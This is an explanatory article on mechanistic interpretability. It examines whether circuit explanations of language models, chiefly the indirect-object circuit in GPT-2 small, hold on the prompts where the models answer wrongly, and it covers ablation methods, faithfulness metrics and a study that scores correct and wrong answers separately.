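# Do mechanistic explanations of language models hold on the inputs where the models fail?

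## What is a circuit explanation, and on which inputs is it tested?

Mechanistic interpretability studies how a trained neural network computes its outputs, in enough detail that a person could write the computation down as an algorithm. Researchers studying language models usually choose one task the model can do, such as completing "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", and search the network for the small part that does it. This part, called a *circuit*, is a subset of the network's components and connections that the researchers propose as the *mechanism* for the task, meaning the causal steps by which parts of the network turn an input into an output.

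The evidence for a circuit comes from particular prompts, and in most published work the model answers nearly all of them correctly. Researchers need further tests to find out whether the same circuit also describes the model when it answers incorrectly, or when the prompt looks unlike those in the test set.

### Inside a transformer

Almost all current language models are transformers. A transformer takes text as a sequence of *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and outputs a probability for every token that might come next. GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019, has 12 layers and about 117 million parameters. It is very small by present standards, but researchers have studied circuits in it more than in any other model.

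The model first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that encodes the token and its position. The *residual stream* starts as this vector and is a running total at each token position. Every later component reads the stream and adds its output to it. Because the final state is a sum, researchers can measure how much any one component added.

Two kinds of component add to the stream. *Attention heads*, of which GPT-2 small has 12 per layer, move information between positions. A head computes a query at the current position and a key at that position and each earlier one. The better a key matches the query, the more the head attends to that key's position, and the more of that position's content (its value) it copies to the current one. *MLP layers* (multi-layer perceptrons) transform the content of each position separately. After the last layer, the model converts the stream into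 one score, called a *logit*, for each token in its vocabulary. The difference between two logits determines the ratio of the two tokens' probabilities, so a difference of 3.56 makes one token about 35 times as probable as the other.

Researchers represent the model's computation as a graph, with attention heads and MLP layers as nodes and an edge wherever one component's output feeds into a later one. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) counts 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small at this level of detail. A circuit contains a small fraction of them.

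### Removing and swapping activity

To find out whether a component matters, researchers interfere with it and watch the model's output. *Ablation* replaces the component's activity with a substitute that lacks what the component contributes on the current prompt. Suppose one head, at the last word of the sentence about the store, adds the name "Mary" to the stream. Mean ablation replaces the head's output with its average over many sentences of the same shape but with other names. The average still indicates that a name comes next, since that is true of all the sentences, but no longer indicates which name. Resample ablation uses the head's output on a single other sentence, say one about Alice, Bob and Carol, so later layers receive a specific but irrelevant name.

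The third option is a learned constant. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, use gradient descent to search for the fixed vector that changes the model's predictions least when it replaces the component on every prompt. They do this because an ablation deletes information, which is the effect researchers want to measure, but can also insert false information that disrupts later layers. They call this second effect spoofing. For the median component of GPT-2 small on the name task, the learned constant did 33.0% as much damage as the mean and 17.7% as much as resampling. None of these replacements contains any information about the current prompt, so the excess damage has to come from spoofing. Older measurements of a component's importance therefore in large part measured spoofing.

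*Activation patching* copies a component's activity from a run on one prompt into a run on another. In an example from *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024), an experimenter runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves the output of one MLP layer. The experimenter then runs the model on "The Colosseum is in", replacing that layer's output with the saved one. If this raises the logit of "Paris" relative to "Rome", the layer carries information about which landmark the sentence mentions. The test does not detect components that handle what the two prompts share, such as English or locations in general. To find the part that tracks language, one would patch from an Italian version of the Colosseum sentence.

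The direction of copying also matters. Copying activity from an intact prompt into a corrupted one shows which activity is sufficient to restore the answer, and copying in the other direction shows which activity is necessary for it. If an output requires both A and B, corrupting A alone breaks the output, but restoring A alone doesn't fix it. If either A or B is enough, restoring A alone fixes the output, but corrupting A alone doesn't break it. Patching in only one direction can therefore miss part of a circuit.

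### The circuit for indirect objects

The best-studied circuit in a language model is for completing sentences like the one about John and Mary. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) named this task *indirect object identification* (IOI). Each prompt mentions two people, repeats one of them as the subject of the second clause, and stops where the other name, the indirect object, should come. Across 100,000 such prompts, GPT-2 small scored the indirect object higher than the subject 99.3% of the time, and the average difference was 3.56 logits.

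A short algorithm can solve the task: find all the names in the sentence, remove any name that appears twice, and output the one that is left. Wang and colleagues traced the computation backwards from the logits with a refined form of activation patching, and identified 26 attention heads that they say carry out this algorithm.

| Heads | Number | Where they act | What they do on the example |
|---|---|---|---|
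| Previous-token | 2 | The word after the first "John" | Copy "John" forward by one position |
| Duplicate-token | 3 | The second "John" | Attend to the first "John" and signal that the name has occurred before |
| Induction | 4 | The second "John" | Produce a similar signal by a longer route, using the previous-token heads |
| S-inhibition | 4 | The last word | Attend to the second "John" and lower the name movers' attention to that name |
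| Name mover | 3 | The last word | Attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Negative name mover | 2 | The last word | Attend to the names as well, but lower their logits |
| Backup name mover | 8 | The last word | Contribute little until an ablation removes the name movers, then take over |

The S-inhibition heads ("S" for subject) are the hinge of the circuit. They change the queries of the name movers, and they do it with two separable signals: one about which name to avoid, and one about which position to avoid. Wang and colleagues separated the two by patching in S-inhibition outputs from altered sentences. The resulting logit difference was close to

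$$2.31\,S_{\text{pos}} + 0.99\,S_{\text{tok}},$$

where each variable is 1 for the original signal and −1 for a reversed one, and $S_{\text{tok}}$ is 0 when the name signal comes from an unrelated name. Position does more of the work than identity.

The last two rows of the table fit the three-step algorithm less well. The negative name movers lower the right answer's score on prompts that the model gets right. Wang and colleagues guessed that this was a form of hedging. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) later studied one of the two, head 7 in layer 10, on ordinary web text. When earlier layers already predict a token that has appeared in the text, this head lowers that token's score. This account covers 76.9% of the head's effect, and under it the head's behaviour in IOI is a special case of this general behaviour. Wang and colleagues found the backup heads by accident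 when they ablated all three name movers. They expected the model to fail at the task, but the logit difference fell by only 5%.

### Scoring a circuit

A circuit's *faithfulness* is how closely it matches the full model, under a stated measure, when everything outside it is ablated. Wang and colleagues compared average logit differences. Write $M$ for the model and $C$ for the circuit with the rest ablated. The share of the logit difference that the circuit recovers is

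$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\,[\,C(x)_{\text{IO}} - C(x)_{\text{S}}\,]}{\mathbb{E}\,[\,M(x)_{\text{IO}} - M(x)_{\text{S}}\,]},$$

where the subscripts pick out the logits of the indirect object and the subject. For the 26 heads it came to 87%. The MLP layers stayed switched on throughout, and with every MLP after the first ablated the model cannot do the task at all, so the 26 heads are a claim about attention and leave the rest of the computation unexplained. Many later studies, including that of Hanna and colleagues, also subtract the score of the fully corrupted model from both terms, so that 0 means no better than corruption and 1 means equal to the model.

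Logit difference has practical advantages. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) points out that it cancels out the effect of a component that raises both names equally. It also gives a negative sign to components that work against the answer. However, it covers only two tokens. GPT-2 small gives the indirect object an average probability of 49% on these prompts, and a large part of the remaining probability is on words other than the two names.

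The other common measure is *KL divergence*, which compares the two full distributions over next tokens:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(M \,\|\, C) = \sum_t p_M(t)\,\log\frac{p_M(t)}{p_C(t)}.$$

The divergence between the model's output and the circuit's is zero when the two are identical. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) introduces ACDC, a search program that uses this divergence to decide which edges to delete. ACDC works back from the output, tries deleting each edge in turn, and makes the deletion permanent if the average divergence from the model rises by less than a set threshold.

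A high score on either measure does not show that the circuit includes every relevant component. Wang and colleagues found that a smaller circuit, without the negative and backup heads, had faithfulness comparable to that of their full circuit. They therefore added a stricter test, completeness, which requires the circuit and the model to behave alike after the same set of heads is removed from both. Removing random sets of heads or whole classes of heads gave small discrepancies, but a deliberate search for bad cases found sets where the discrepancy reached 3.09 logits, or 87% of the original logit difference.

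### Where the choice of inputs enters

The faithfulness scores of the IOI circuit are averages over sentences generated from templates. Wang and colleagues wrote 15 templates, most of which put two people in a place together and then have one give the other an object. They used each template in two name orders and filled it from a list of 100 English first names and a hand-made list of 20 common words for places and objects, all of them single tokens. An *input regime* is a class of inputs defined by a stated property. This one is narrow, with only two people and a few sentence structures. The circuit's *domain of validity* is the set of inputs on which someone has shown that it describes the model. Until the circuit is tested on other inputs, that set can be no larger than the regime. Heimersheim and Nanda argue more generally that patching supports no claims about behaviour outside the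 prompts used.

The choice of replacement prompts narrows the claim further. Wang and colleagues replaced activity with its average over sentences containing three different names. Averages over ordinary IOI sentences would have preserved the information that some name occurs twice, which is part of what the circuit is supposed to compute. Three-name sentences remove that information but keep everything else the templates share, including whatever leads the model to predict a name next. The circuit therefore explains only how the model picks between two names once it is going to output a name. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) conclude in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* that the ablation partly defines the task, and that anyone who wants the circuit to include the step that leads the model to output a name should set activity to zero instead.

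The same model and prompts can have two different correct circuits, depending on the ablation method. One demonstration uses toy transformers that a compiler builds from a known program, so the right answer is not in dispute. One connection in such a model carries only information about token positions. Positions are the same for every prompt, so resample ablation leaves this information intact and the connection appears unnecessary. Zero ablation destroys the information, which makes the connection essential.

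Miller and colleagues found that the IOI circuit, though faithful on average, is unfaithful on many individual prompts. The share of the logit difference recovered had an interquartile range of up to 50%, with outliers in the tens of thousands of percent. The circuit did consistently better on one name order than on the other. Computing the percentage for each prompt before averaging gave a substantially higher score than averaging first. The outliers require a denominator close to zero, meaning that the model was nearly undecided between the two names. Those prompts are the closest to the model's errors, and a single overall average hides them.

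Finally, researchers pick tasks that the model does well. The workflow that Conmy and colleagues distilled from earlier studies begins with observing a behaviour that the network displays and building a dataset that reproduces it. *MechRL* (2026), which trains a reinforcement-learning agent to search for circuits, still starts this way. Some studies also remove inputs that the model handles poorly. Hanna and colleagues did this for GPT-2 small on a task about naming categories ("diamonds, and other" should lead to "gems"). Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for comparing interpretability methods, state that a model should generally do a task well for the analysis to be meaningful. In the half of the benchmark that tests for specific concepts inside a model, they discard every example the model gets wrong.

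There is a good reason for this policy, since a circuit for a task the model cannot do would not explain any particular behavior. But the policy leaves few errors to examine. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, generated 100,000 IOI prompts, and GPT-2 small preferred the wrong name on 884 of them. The number of errors also depends on how an error is defined. When Mueller and colleagues let the model produce any token on their version of the task, its accuracy was 92%.

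### Doing the task and matching the model

"Faithfulness" can mean that a circuit gives the right answer about as well as the model does, or that it does what the model does, right or wrong. Li and Janson illustrate the difference with a hypothetical model that computes a nearly optimal answer and then adds noise, which changes individual predictions but not average performance. An explanation that describes only the first step does the task as well as the model, but it is an incomplete description of the model because it omits the noise.

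Mueller and colleagues found that studies mix the two goals, sometimes searching for a circuit that performs the task well but scoring it on how closely it matches the model, or the reverse. They split the measure into two scores. One rewards circuits that perform well, and the other penalises any difference from the model, even when the circuit performs better than the model. When Miller and colleagues ablated individual connections outside the IOI circuit, instead of whole heads, the median share of the logit difference recovered was well over 100%, which means the circuit outperformed GPT-2 small on the task instead of matching it.

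If only the top answer counts, agreeing with the model is the same as answering correctly on every prompt the model gets right. When the model is wrong, a circuit that gives the right answer has failed to describe it. On the prompts of Zhang and colleagues, a rule that always picks the correct name would score 100% on the task and agree with GPT-2 small 99.1% of the time, but it would reproduce none of the model's 884 errors. The three-step algorithm of Wang and colleagues, read literally, is such a rule, because none of its steps can go wrong.

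KL divergence is meant to address the second question, since it compares the circuit's output with the model's own. But it is averaged over prompts, and the model errs on under 1% of IOI prompts, so a search program can score very well while ignoring those errors. Zhang and colleagues therefore score the prompts the model gets right separately from those it gets wrong. On IOI, they find that circuits that reproduce nearly all of the model's correct answers fail to reproduce most of its wrong ones.

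### How an explanation can fail to carry over

When a circuit passes its tests in one regime but fails in another, or on the errors within the first, one possible reason is that other components take part. Wang and colleagues describe a toy model with two identical circuits in parallel, either of which is enough to produce the answer. A researcher who finds one of them will measure perfect faithfulness and have no reason to look for the other until an input requires it. The backup name movers in GPT-2 small are redundant components of roughly this kind, although they were activated by an ablation rather than an unusual sentence.

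The same components can also carry different signals. When Wang and colleagues replaced the outputs of the four S-inhibition heads with outputs from sentences in which both signals pointed the other way, the logit difference fell from 3.55 to −3.16, and the name movers attended to the subject and copied it. In such a case, an explanation would still list the right components but would be wrong about what they pass to one another. Something similar may occur without any intervention. In sentences that repeat both names, the S-inhibition heads also attend to the second mention of the indirect object, which the original analysis did not cover.

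The remaining possibility is that a competing mechanism determines the output. At the last word of an IOI prompt, the name movers raise the score of "Mary" and the negative name movers lower it, while one of the eight backup heads attends mostly to the first "John" and raises the score of that name. On a typical prompt, the total favours "Mary" by a wide margin. If the name movers contributed less on some prompt, the model could answer "John" even though every head was working as usual. To predict this failure, an explanation must specify the strength of each contribution on a given input, and the three-step algorithm contains no quantities.

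These failures need different fixes and can occur together. In the IOI errors that Zhang and colleagues traced, heads outside the published circuit changed the signals reaching the heads inside it.

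## Do circuits reproduce the mistakes their models make?

The best-studied circuit in a language model does not reproduce most of its model's mistakes. When GPT-2 small picks the wrong name on an indirect object identification (IOI) prompt, the published 26-head circuit picks the right one about 85% of the time under mean ablation. This figure comes from a September 2026 study by Zhang and colleagues, who measured the share of a model's errors that a circuit reproduces across several tasks, models and search methods. Earlier work examined particular failures, such as the rules of thumb behind wrong sums, or looked for the single prompts on which a circuit and its model differ most.

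### Scoring right and wrong answers separately

Zhang and colleagues treat each prompt as a choice from a fixed list of candidates, which on IOI are the two names in the sentence. The model's choice is the candidate with the highest logit, and it is an error if it differs from the correct answer. Write $\hat{y}_M(x)$ for the model's choice on prompt $x$, $\hat{y}_C(x)$ for the circuit's choice and $y(x)$ for the correct answer. *Correct agreement* and *error agreement* are then

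$$A_{\text{ok}} = \Pr[\hat{y}_C(x) = \hat{y}_M(x) \mid \hat{y}_M(x) = y(x)],$$

$$A_{\text{err}} = \Pr[\hat{y}_C(x) = \hat{y}_M(x) \mid \hat{y}_M(x) \neq y(x)],$$

and the gap is $A_{\text{ok}} - A_{\text{err}}$. To score on error agreement, a circuit has to give the same wrong answer as the model. On IOI there is only one wrong answer, so a circuit that fails to reproduce an error has corrected it, and a coin flip would reproduce half of the errors. With more candidates, a circuit can also miss by making a different mistake.

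The test needs a task at which the model fails reasonably often, and this rules out some standard ones. Zhang and colleagues left out a task about completing a span of years, because GPT-2 small always gets it right, and two tasks from the MIB benchmark with only seven and five errors in their test sets. They kept the following:

| Task | Model | Candidates | Errors in the test set |
|---|---|---|---|
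| IOI | GPT-2 small | 2 names | 884 of 100,000 |
| Docstring | Four-layer transformer without MLPs | 14 argument names | 3,536 of 10,000 |
| ARC-Easy | Llama-3.1 8B | Answer letters | 91 of 1,188 |
| ARC-Easy | Gemma-2 2B | Answer letters | 261 of 1,188 |
| ARC-Challenge | Llama-3.1 8B | Answer letters | 122 of 586 |
| ARC-Challenge | Gemma-2 2B | Answer letters | 237 of 586 |
| ARC-Challenge | Qwen-2.5 0.5B | Answer letters | 271 of 586 |
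| Subtraction | Llama-3.1 8B | Numbers from 0 to 99 | 56 of 1,000 |

In the docstring task, the model reads the first line of a Python function and part of its documentation, then predicts which argument the documentation will describe next. If the function takes "state", "size" and "shape" in that order, and the documentation has covered the first two, the answer is "shape". ARC, the AI2 Reasoning Challenge, contains grade-school science questions with four options each, divided into an easy set and a harder one.

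For IOI and docstring, Zhang and colleagues tested the circuits that earlier researchers had found by hand, along with circuits from search programs. One program was ACDC, which deletes edges one at a time. Another was EAP-IG (edge attribution patching with integrated gradients), which Hanna and colleagues designed to avoid patching every edge separately. It estimates how much the loss would change if an edge from component $u$ to component $v$ carried corrupted activity:

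$$(z'_u - z_u)\cdot\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\nabla_v L\!\left(z' + \tfrac{k}{m}(z - z')\right).$$

The first factor is the difference between $u$'s outputs on the corrupted and the intact prompt. The second is the slope of the loss with respect to $v$'s input, averaged over $m$ blends of the two prompts' embeddings, $z'$ and $z$. The blending is essential when the loss is KL divergence from the model's own output on the intact prompt. On that prompt the divergence is at its minimum, so the slope is zero for every edge.

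The third program, Edge Pruning, puts an adjustable gate on each edge and uses gradient descent to close as many gates as possible while keeping the output distribution similar to the model's. Zhang and colleagues ran it on IOI only. All three programs used KL divergence from the model's distribution as their objective, and none used the correct answers. They therefore penalized a mismatch on a prompt the model got wrong as much as an equal mismatch on one it got right.

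### How many errors the circuits reproduce

Zhang and colleagues evaluated each circuit in three ways, replacing the activity outside it with averages, with activity from another prompt, or with constants fitted to minimise KL divergence from the model. Each cell below gives correct agreement and then error agreement, in percent.

| Task and circuit | Size | Mean | Resample | Learned constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
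| IOI, by hand | 26 heads | 99.5 / 15.2 | 91.2 / 40.6 | 100.0 / 10.0 |
| IOI, ACDC | 402 edges | 97.3 / 11.8 | 91.5 / 24.8 | 99.7 / 8.1 |
| IOI, EAP-IG | 6,498 edges | 99.1 / 41.7 | 97.8 / 51.4 | 99.8 / 44.0 |
| IOI, Edge Pruning | 256–268 edges | 98.3 / 11.4 | 93.7 / 17.6 | 99.2 / 15.2 |
| Docstring, by hand | 8 heads | 77.1 / 35.8 | 47.2 / 38.9 | 81.6 / 42.5 |
| Docstring, ACDC | 129 edges | 67.7 / 53.3 | 71.7 / 56.3 | 83.4 / 41.5 |
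| Docstring, ACDC | 52 edges | 74.8 / 37.2 | 59.0 / 42.0 | 78.9 / 39.1 |
| Docstring, EAP-IG | 500 edges | 65.6 / 69.4 | 66.3 / 66.3 | 89.9 / 60.0 |

On IOI under mean ablation, the four circuits reproduce between 97.3% and 99.5% of the model's correct answers but only 11.4% to 41.7% of its errors, which is below the 50% a coin flip would reproduce. The best of the four contains a fifth of all the edges in GPT-2 small, a large share for a circuit that is supposed to be a small part of the network.

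Under mean ablation, the hand-made circuit recovers 95.6% of the model's average logit difference, so the usual score shows no sign of a problem. The Edge Pruning circuits recover 149%, which means they favor the right name more strongly than the model does, so it is unsurprising that they correct most of its mistakes.

Fitting the constants to the model's output doesn't help the hand-made circuit reproduce the model's errors either. Its correct agreement rises to 100%, but its error agreement falls to 10%. The fit minimises an average over prompts, and the model gets only 1% of them wrong. Resampling raises error agreement to 40.6%, but the circuit then picks the wrong name on about 9% of the prompts that the model gets right, so it probably reproduces some of the extra errors only because it errs more often in general.

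The hand-made circuit also illustrates how a pooled score can hide all of this. Suppose it runs on all 100,000 test prompts under mean ablation. It disagrees with the model on about 500 of the 99,116 prompts that the model gets right, and on about 750 of the 884 that it gets wrong. Overall agreement is

$$0.99116 \times 99.5\% + 0.00884 \times 15.2\% \approx 98.8\%.$$

A rule of always choosing the indirect object scores 99.1% on this measure. It therefore describes GPT-2 small better than the circuit does by this measure, although it involves no mechanism and explains none of the model's errors.

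Pooled scores of this kind are still in use. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by largely the same group, reports that the published IOI circuit agrees with GPT-2 small 99.00% of the time when scored against all of the model's answers, including its mistakes. The test set has 100 prompts, on which the model makes about one error on average, so the score is almost entirely evidence about correct answers.

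The docstring task is the exception. Under mean ablation, the EAP-IG circuit reproduces 69.4% of the model's errors but only 65.6% of its correct answers. Picking one of the 14 candidates at random would match about 7% of the errors, so this circuit clearly captures something about how the model fails, though it matches the model rather poorly overall. With learned constants, it reproduces 89.9% of correct answers and 60.0% of errors, which is probably the best result in the table. A small gap between the two rates does not by itself show that a circuit is good. For the hand-made docstring circuit, resampling shrinks the gap from 41.3 points to 8.2, mainly because agreement on correct answers falls from 77.1% to 47.2%.

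Zhang and colleagues used EAP-IG to build circuits of increasing size for ARC and subtraction. For Gemma on ARC-Challenge, circuits of most sizes still reproduced correct answers more often than errors. For example, the circuit with 1% of the edges reproduced 80.3% of correct answers and 54.4% of errors. On subtraction, the circuits' logit differences stayed within 0.4% of the model's on average across sizes, but error agreement is harder to judge because the test set has only 56 errors. A measured agreement of 50% would be uncertain by about 13 points in either direction.

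### Could something simpler explain the gap?

Circuits may fail to reproduce errors because the search programs have too few to learn from. The IOI prompts used for discovery contained 135 errors among 13,000. Zhang and colleagues therefore reran ACDC on IOI and gave the errors half of the total weight in the objective. Error agreement under mean ablation rose from 9.3% to 37.0%, while correct agreement fell from 98.7% to 91.0%. At the natural error rate, the reweighted circuit would reproduce about 245 more errors and about 7,600 fewer correct answers in 100,000 prompts. A discovery set of 500 errors and 500 correct answers gave a similar result, with 44.2% error agreement and 91.4% correct agreement.

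Rarity explains even less on ARC. Errors made up 38.4% of the discovery prompts for Gemma on ARC-Challenge, and the gap was there anyway.

On IOI, circuits preserved fewer errors than correct answers even when the model's *margins* were similar. A model's margin on a prompt is the difference between its two highest candidate logits. If errors tend to have small margins, a slight inaccuracy in a circuit could flip them, but it should flip correct answers with small margins about as often. Zhang and colleagues tested this by pairing errors with correct answers whose margins differed by at most 0.1 logits. They found partners for 805 of the 884 IOI errors. Under mean ablation, the hand-made circuit preserved 94.9% of the matched correct answers and 14.8% of the matched errors, so it evidently pushes close calls towards the right name. Across all twelve combinations of IOI circuit and ablation,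 gaps of 21.6 to 88.2 percentage points remained after matching.

On ARC, close calls explain much more of the gap between how often circuits reproduce correct answers and how often they reproduce errors. A circuit with 2% of Llama's edges reproduced 80.0% of all correct answers on ARC-Challenge and 54.9% of errors, but only 46.7% of the correct answers that Llama chose by a small margin. Small margins therefore explain that gap. For Gemma on ARC-Easy, however, gaps of 15 to 21 points remained at three circuit sizes after errors were matched with correct answers of similar margin. On subtraction, only 20 of the 56 errors could be matched, which is too few to tell whether margins explain the gap.

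If the IOI circuit favours the right name, it may only need a fixed amount added to the subject's logit, which would require no new mechanism. Such a shift accounts for one apparent success. When Zhang and colleagues used replacement activity specific to error prompts, error agreement on IOI rose, but a fixed shift towards the subject reproduced at least as many errors while losing about as many correct answers.

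A similar adjustment worked surprisingly well for Qwen on ARC-Challenge. Zhang and colleagues fitted one constant per answer candidate and added it to the output of a circuit with 2% of the edges. On 169 held-out questions, error agreement rose from 38.5% to 62.8%, and correct agreement rose from 59.3% to 70.3%. Much of what this circuit missed was a general preference for some candidates over others. In other cases, making a circuit err as often as the model did not reliably make it err on the same prompts.

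The ablation itself could also be at fault, because it changes the signals that reach the heads inside a circuit. Geng and colleagues call this context distortion and show that it can make the standard scores misleading. They took pairs of equal-sized circuits from four search methods and compared their KL scores with their performance on held-out prompts. On four tasks in pretrained language models, under resampling, the score ranked the worse-performing circuit higher in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, depending on the search method. They then picked 100 pairs that were persistently misranked, drawn from these tasks and from artificial models with known circuits. Restoring some of the original signals, without changing which components belonged to either circuit, reversed the ranking in 96 of them. In 60 cases, restoring about 5% of the groups of connections they tested was enough.

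So a circuit can perform badly because of errors outside it, but this is only a partial defence of the circuit. If its heads depend on a signal that varies from prompt to prompt, an explanation that omits the signal's source leaves out part of the mechanism. Geng and colleagues suggest that future methods should test whether such sources belong in the circuit.

### Restoring the missing heads

Zhang and colleagues ran a test of this kind on IOI. They started from the published 26-head circuit under mean ablation and looked for omitted heads that would bring the errors back. They could add any of GPT-2 small's 144 heads at any of 25 kinds of position, such as the last word, the correct name or either mention of the subject. Excluding the combinations of head and position already in the circuit, there were 3,574 possible additions.

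In each round, the search used gradients to rank the additions by how much they were estimated to move the circuit towards the model's choices, both right and wrong. It then measured the actual effects of the top-ranked additions, alone and in groups, on 42,584 prompts with 463 errors. A group's score was its error agreement, minus a small penalty for each added head output and a large penalty if correct agreement fell by more than half a point. Finally, on separate prompts, the search removed every addition it could while keeping at least 90% of the improvement. This left 63 additions, each a specific head at one kind of position.

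Zhang and colleagues froze this extended circuit and ran it on 26,000 further prompts, of which the model got 225 wrong. Error agreement rose from 14.2% to 75.1%, and correct agreement fell from 99.34% to 98.93%. The circuit reproduced 137 more of the model's errors and 106 fewer of its correct answers.

Random extensions with a matching structure reached between 17.3% and 41.3% error agreement, with a median of 29.3%, so including more of the model in the circuit helps somewhat but leaves agreement far below 75%. Zhang and colleagues also added the constant push towards the subject to the original circuit, setting its size so that the circuit's correct agreement matched that of the extended one. This reproduced only 20.4% of the errors. For IOI, this is strong evidence that the original circuit lacks information about individual prompts and not just a general tilt.

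The improvement also held under a different ablation method. With resampling, the additions raised agreement with the model from 40.9% to 60.9% on its errors and from 91.4% to 97.7% on its correct answers.

But the repair more than triples the circuit, from 26 nodes to 89, and the larger circuit still misses 56 of the 225 errors. On another 5,200 prompts, correct agreement fell by 0.85 points, more than the half point the search was meant to allow. The repair covers only one circuit for one task, and Zhang and colleagues do not claim that the same mechanisms cause errors elsewhere.

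### Two computations that the circuit left out

Zhang and colleagues traced the 137 errors that the extended circuit newly reproduced to find out what the additions do. One example is "Then, Sara and Courtney went to the hospital. Courtney gave a bone to". The right answer is "Sara", but GPT-2 small scores "Courtney" higher. The extended circuit reproduces this error, while the original circuit gives the right answer.

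The main difference is in the S-inhibition heads. In the extended circuit, the added heads bring in information about the object, here the bone, which changes what the S-inhibition heads read at the second mention of the subject. Their altered output changes the name movers' queries, so the name movers attend more to the subject and copy it.

Zhang and colleagues confirmed this route by patching. They isolated the change in what the S-inhibition heads pass on from the subject's second mention and inserted it into the name movers' queries in the original circuit, leaving the keys and values unchanged. The circuit then gave the model's wrong answer on 120 of the 137 prompts.

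Zhang and colleagues tested the role of the object by replacing it with "snack" in a copy of each prompt, so that "gave a bone to" became "gave a snack to". They ran the circuit on the original prompt with its original attention weights, but whatever the added heads copied from the object's position came from the "snack" version. This change alone restored the correct name on 107 of the 137 prompts. When they repeated the substitution while holding the S-inhibition heads' outputs at their earlier values, 68 of the 107 corrections disappeared. Roughly two thirds of the object's influence therefore depends on the S-inhibition heads, and the rest takes other routes. The experiment does not show which property of the object matters, but the three-step algorithm for IOI involves only names and gives no reason to expect different answers for a bone and a snack.

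The other omitted computation concerns the correct name. Five first-layer heads act at the indirect object's position, and later MLP layers transform their output, which changes the keys that the name movers use to find that name. In another example from the study, where the right answer is "Katie", the ordinary name movers retrieve less of "Katie" and a negative name mover retrieves more of it. Both changes make the model less likely to answer "Katie", and it answers "Vanessa".

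Inserting the changed keys at the position of the correct name made the original circuit reproduce the error on 35 of the 137 prompts. Inserting changed keys only at the other positions did not reproduce the error on any prompt. The queries were enough on 120 prompts and the keys on 35, so there must be at least 18 prompts where either change was enough by itself.

Two of the five first-layer heads were already in the published circuit as duplicate-token heads, but only at the second mention of the subject. The circuit did not include what they do at another word, so a reader who checked only a list of its heads would count both as explained.

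### Does a circuit have to reproduce errors?

There is a reasonable case that a circuit need not reproduce its model's mistakes. A circuit for indirect object identification (IOI) explains how the model identifies indirect objects, which the model fails to do when it makes an error. Researchers who want to know how a network can do the task at all may not need to account for the influences that occasionally cause errors. Requiring an explanation to match every output can also be excessive. A network with random weights does nothing of interest, yet an explanation that reproduced all its outputs would be enormous.

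The two scores that Mueller and colleagues define in the MIB benchmark give this position a formal place. One is for finding components that improve performance on a task, the other for finding any component with a strong effect on it, good or bad, and they call both goals valid. Let $f(C_k)$ be the faithfulness of a circuit that contains a fraction $k$ of the model's edges. The circuit performance ratio and the circuit-model distance are

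$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk, \qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(C_k)|\,dk.$$

A circuit that leaves out the components working against the right answer can have $f$ above 1. This raises its CPR, where higher is better, but worsens its CMD, where 0 is best. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025), which reports on an open competition built on MIB, recommends CMD when the goal is to explain the whole algorithm behind a behaviour, including unwanted behaviour.

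The choice of scoring rule or objective affects which components a search finds. Hanna and colleagues note that selecting the edges with the highest signed scores would give a better-performing circuit but would discard components that matter because they lower performance. They select by absolute value instead. When Conmy and colleagues had ACDC maximise the logit difference on IOI, it found no negative name movers at any threshold. It did find them at a low threshold when the objective was KL divergence.

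Yet CMD does not test whether circuits reproduce errors either. It uses average logit differences, so a circuit that is too confident on some prompts and not confident enough on others can still score well. It also gives most of the weight to large circuits, because circuits with more than a tenth of the edges cover 90% of the integral. Gemma's circuits for ARC-Challenge had a CMD of 0.055, which is close to perfect, but the circuit with 1% of the edges failed to reproduce nearly half of the model's errors.

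One successful entry in the competition may have made it harder for circuits to reproduce the model's errors. Its designers removed edges that helped on some samples of prompts and hurt on others. Arad and colleagues suggest that this brought the circuits closer to the model by suppressing components with strong but inconsistent effects. But such edges are also an obvious possible cause when a model gets a few prompts wrong. The competition scored only averages, so its results do not show whether the removed edges caused errors.

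The repair experiment indicates that the model's errors on IOI are largely systematic rather than noise. The same 63 additions recovered most of the errors on prompts not used in the search, and 120 of the 137 traced errors could arise through one route. That route also runs through the heads that produce the correct answers, so the object probably influences the model on many prompts it gets right, but too weakly to change the answer. If so, the published circuit leaves out part of how the model does the task even when it succeeds.

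Restricting an explanation to prompts the model answers correctly also creates a practical problem, because people then need to know the right answer to tell whether the explanation applies. This does no harm on IOI, where a simple rule gives the right answer. But people often most want an explanation of the model's behaviour on questions whose answers are unknown, and there they cannot tell whether the explanation applies.

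Miller and colleagues advise researchers to consider exactly which task they expect a circuit to perform, and this resolves much of the disagreement. A circuit can correctly explain how a model is able to pick the right name without explaining which name it will pick. Zhang and colleagues are right that a circuit must reproduce the model's errors to explain which name it will pick, and right to recommend that researchers report the two kinds of agreement separately. They add that reproducing errors is not sufficient. Adding fitted constants to Qwen's ARC-Challenge circuit reproduced many more of the model's errors, without adding any of the model's components to the circuit.

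## What happens to a circuit explanation on unusual and adversarial inputs?

A circuit can also misdescribe its model on prompts that the model answers correctly. Average scores hide these prompts as easily as they hide the model's errors, so some researchers look for the individual cases where a circuit and its model differ most. Others change the prompt to break an assumption of the proposed algorithm. The circuit for indirect object identification (IOI) in GPT-2 small fails both kinds of test on short, ordinary sentences. Other evidence supports mechanistic explanations. In a larger model, checking whether a known mechanism is at work predicts quite accurately which unfamiliar prompts the model will get wrong.

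### The worst cases within a task

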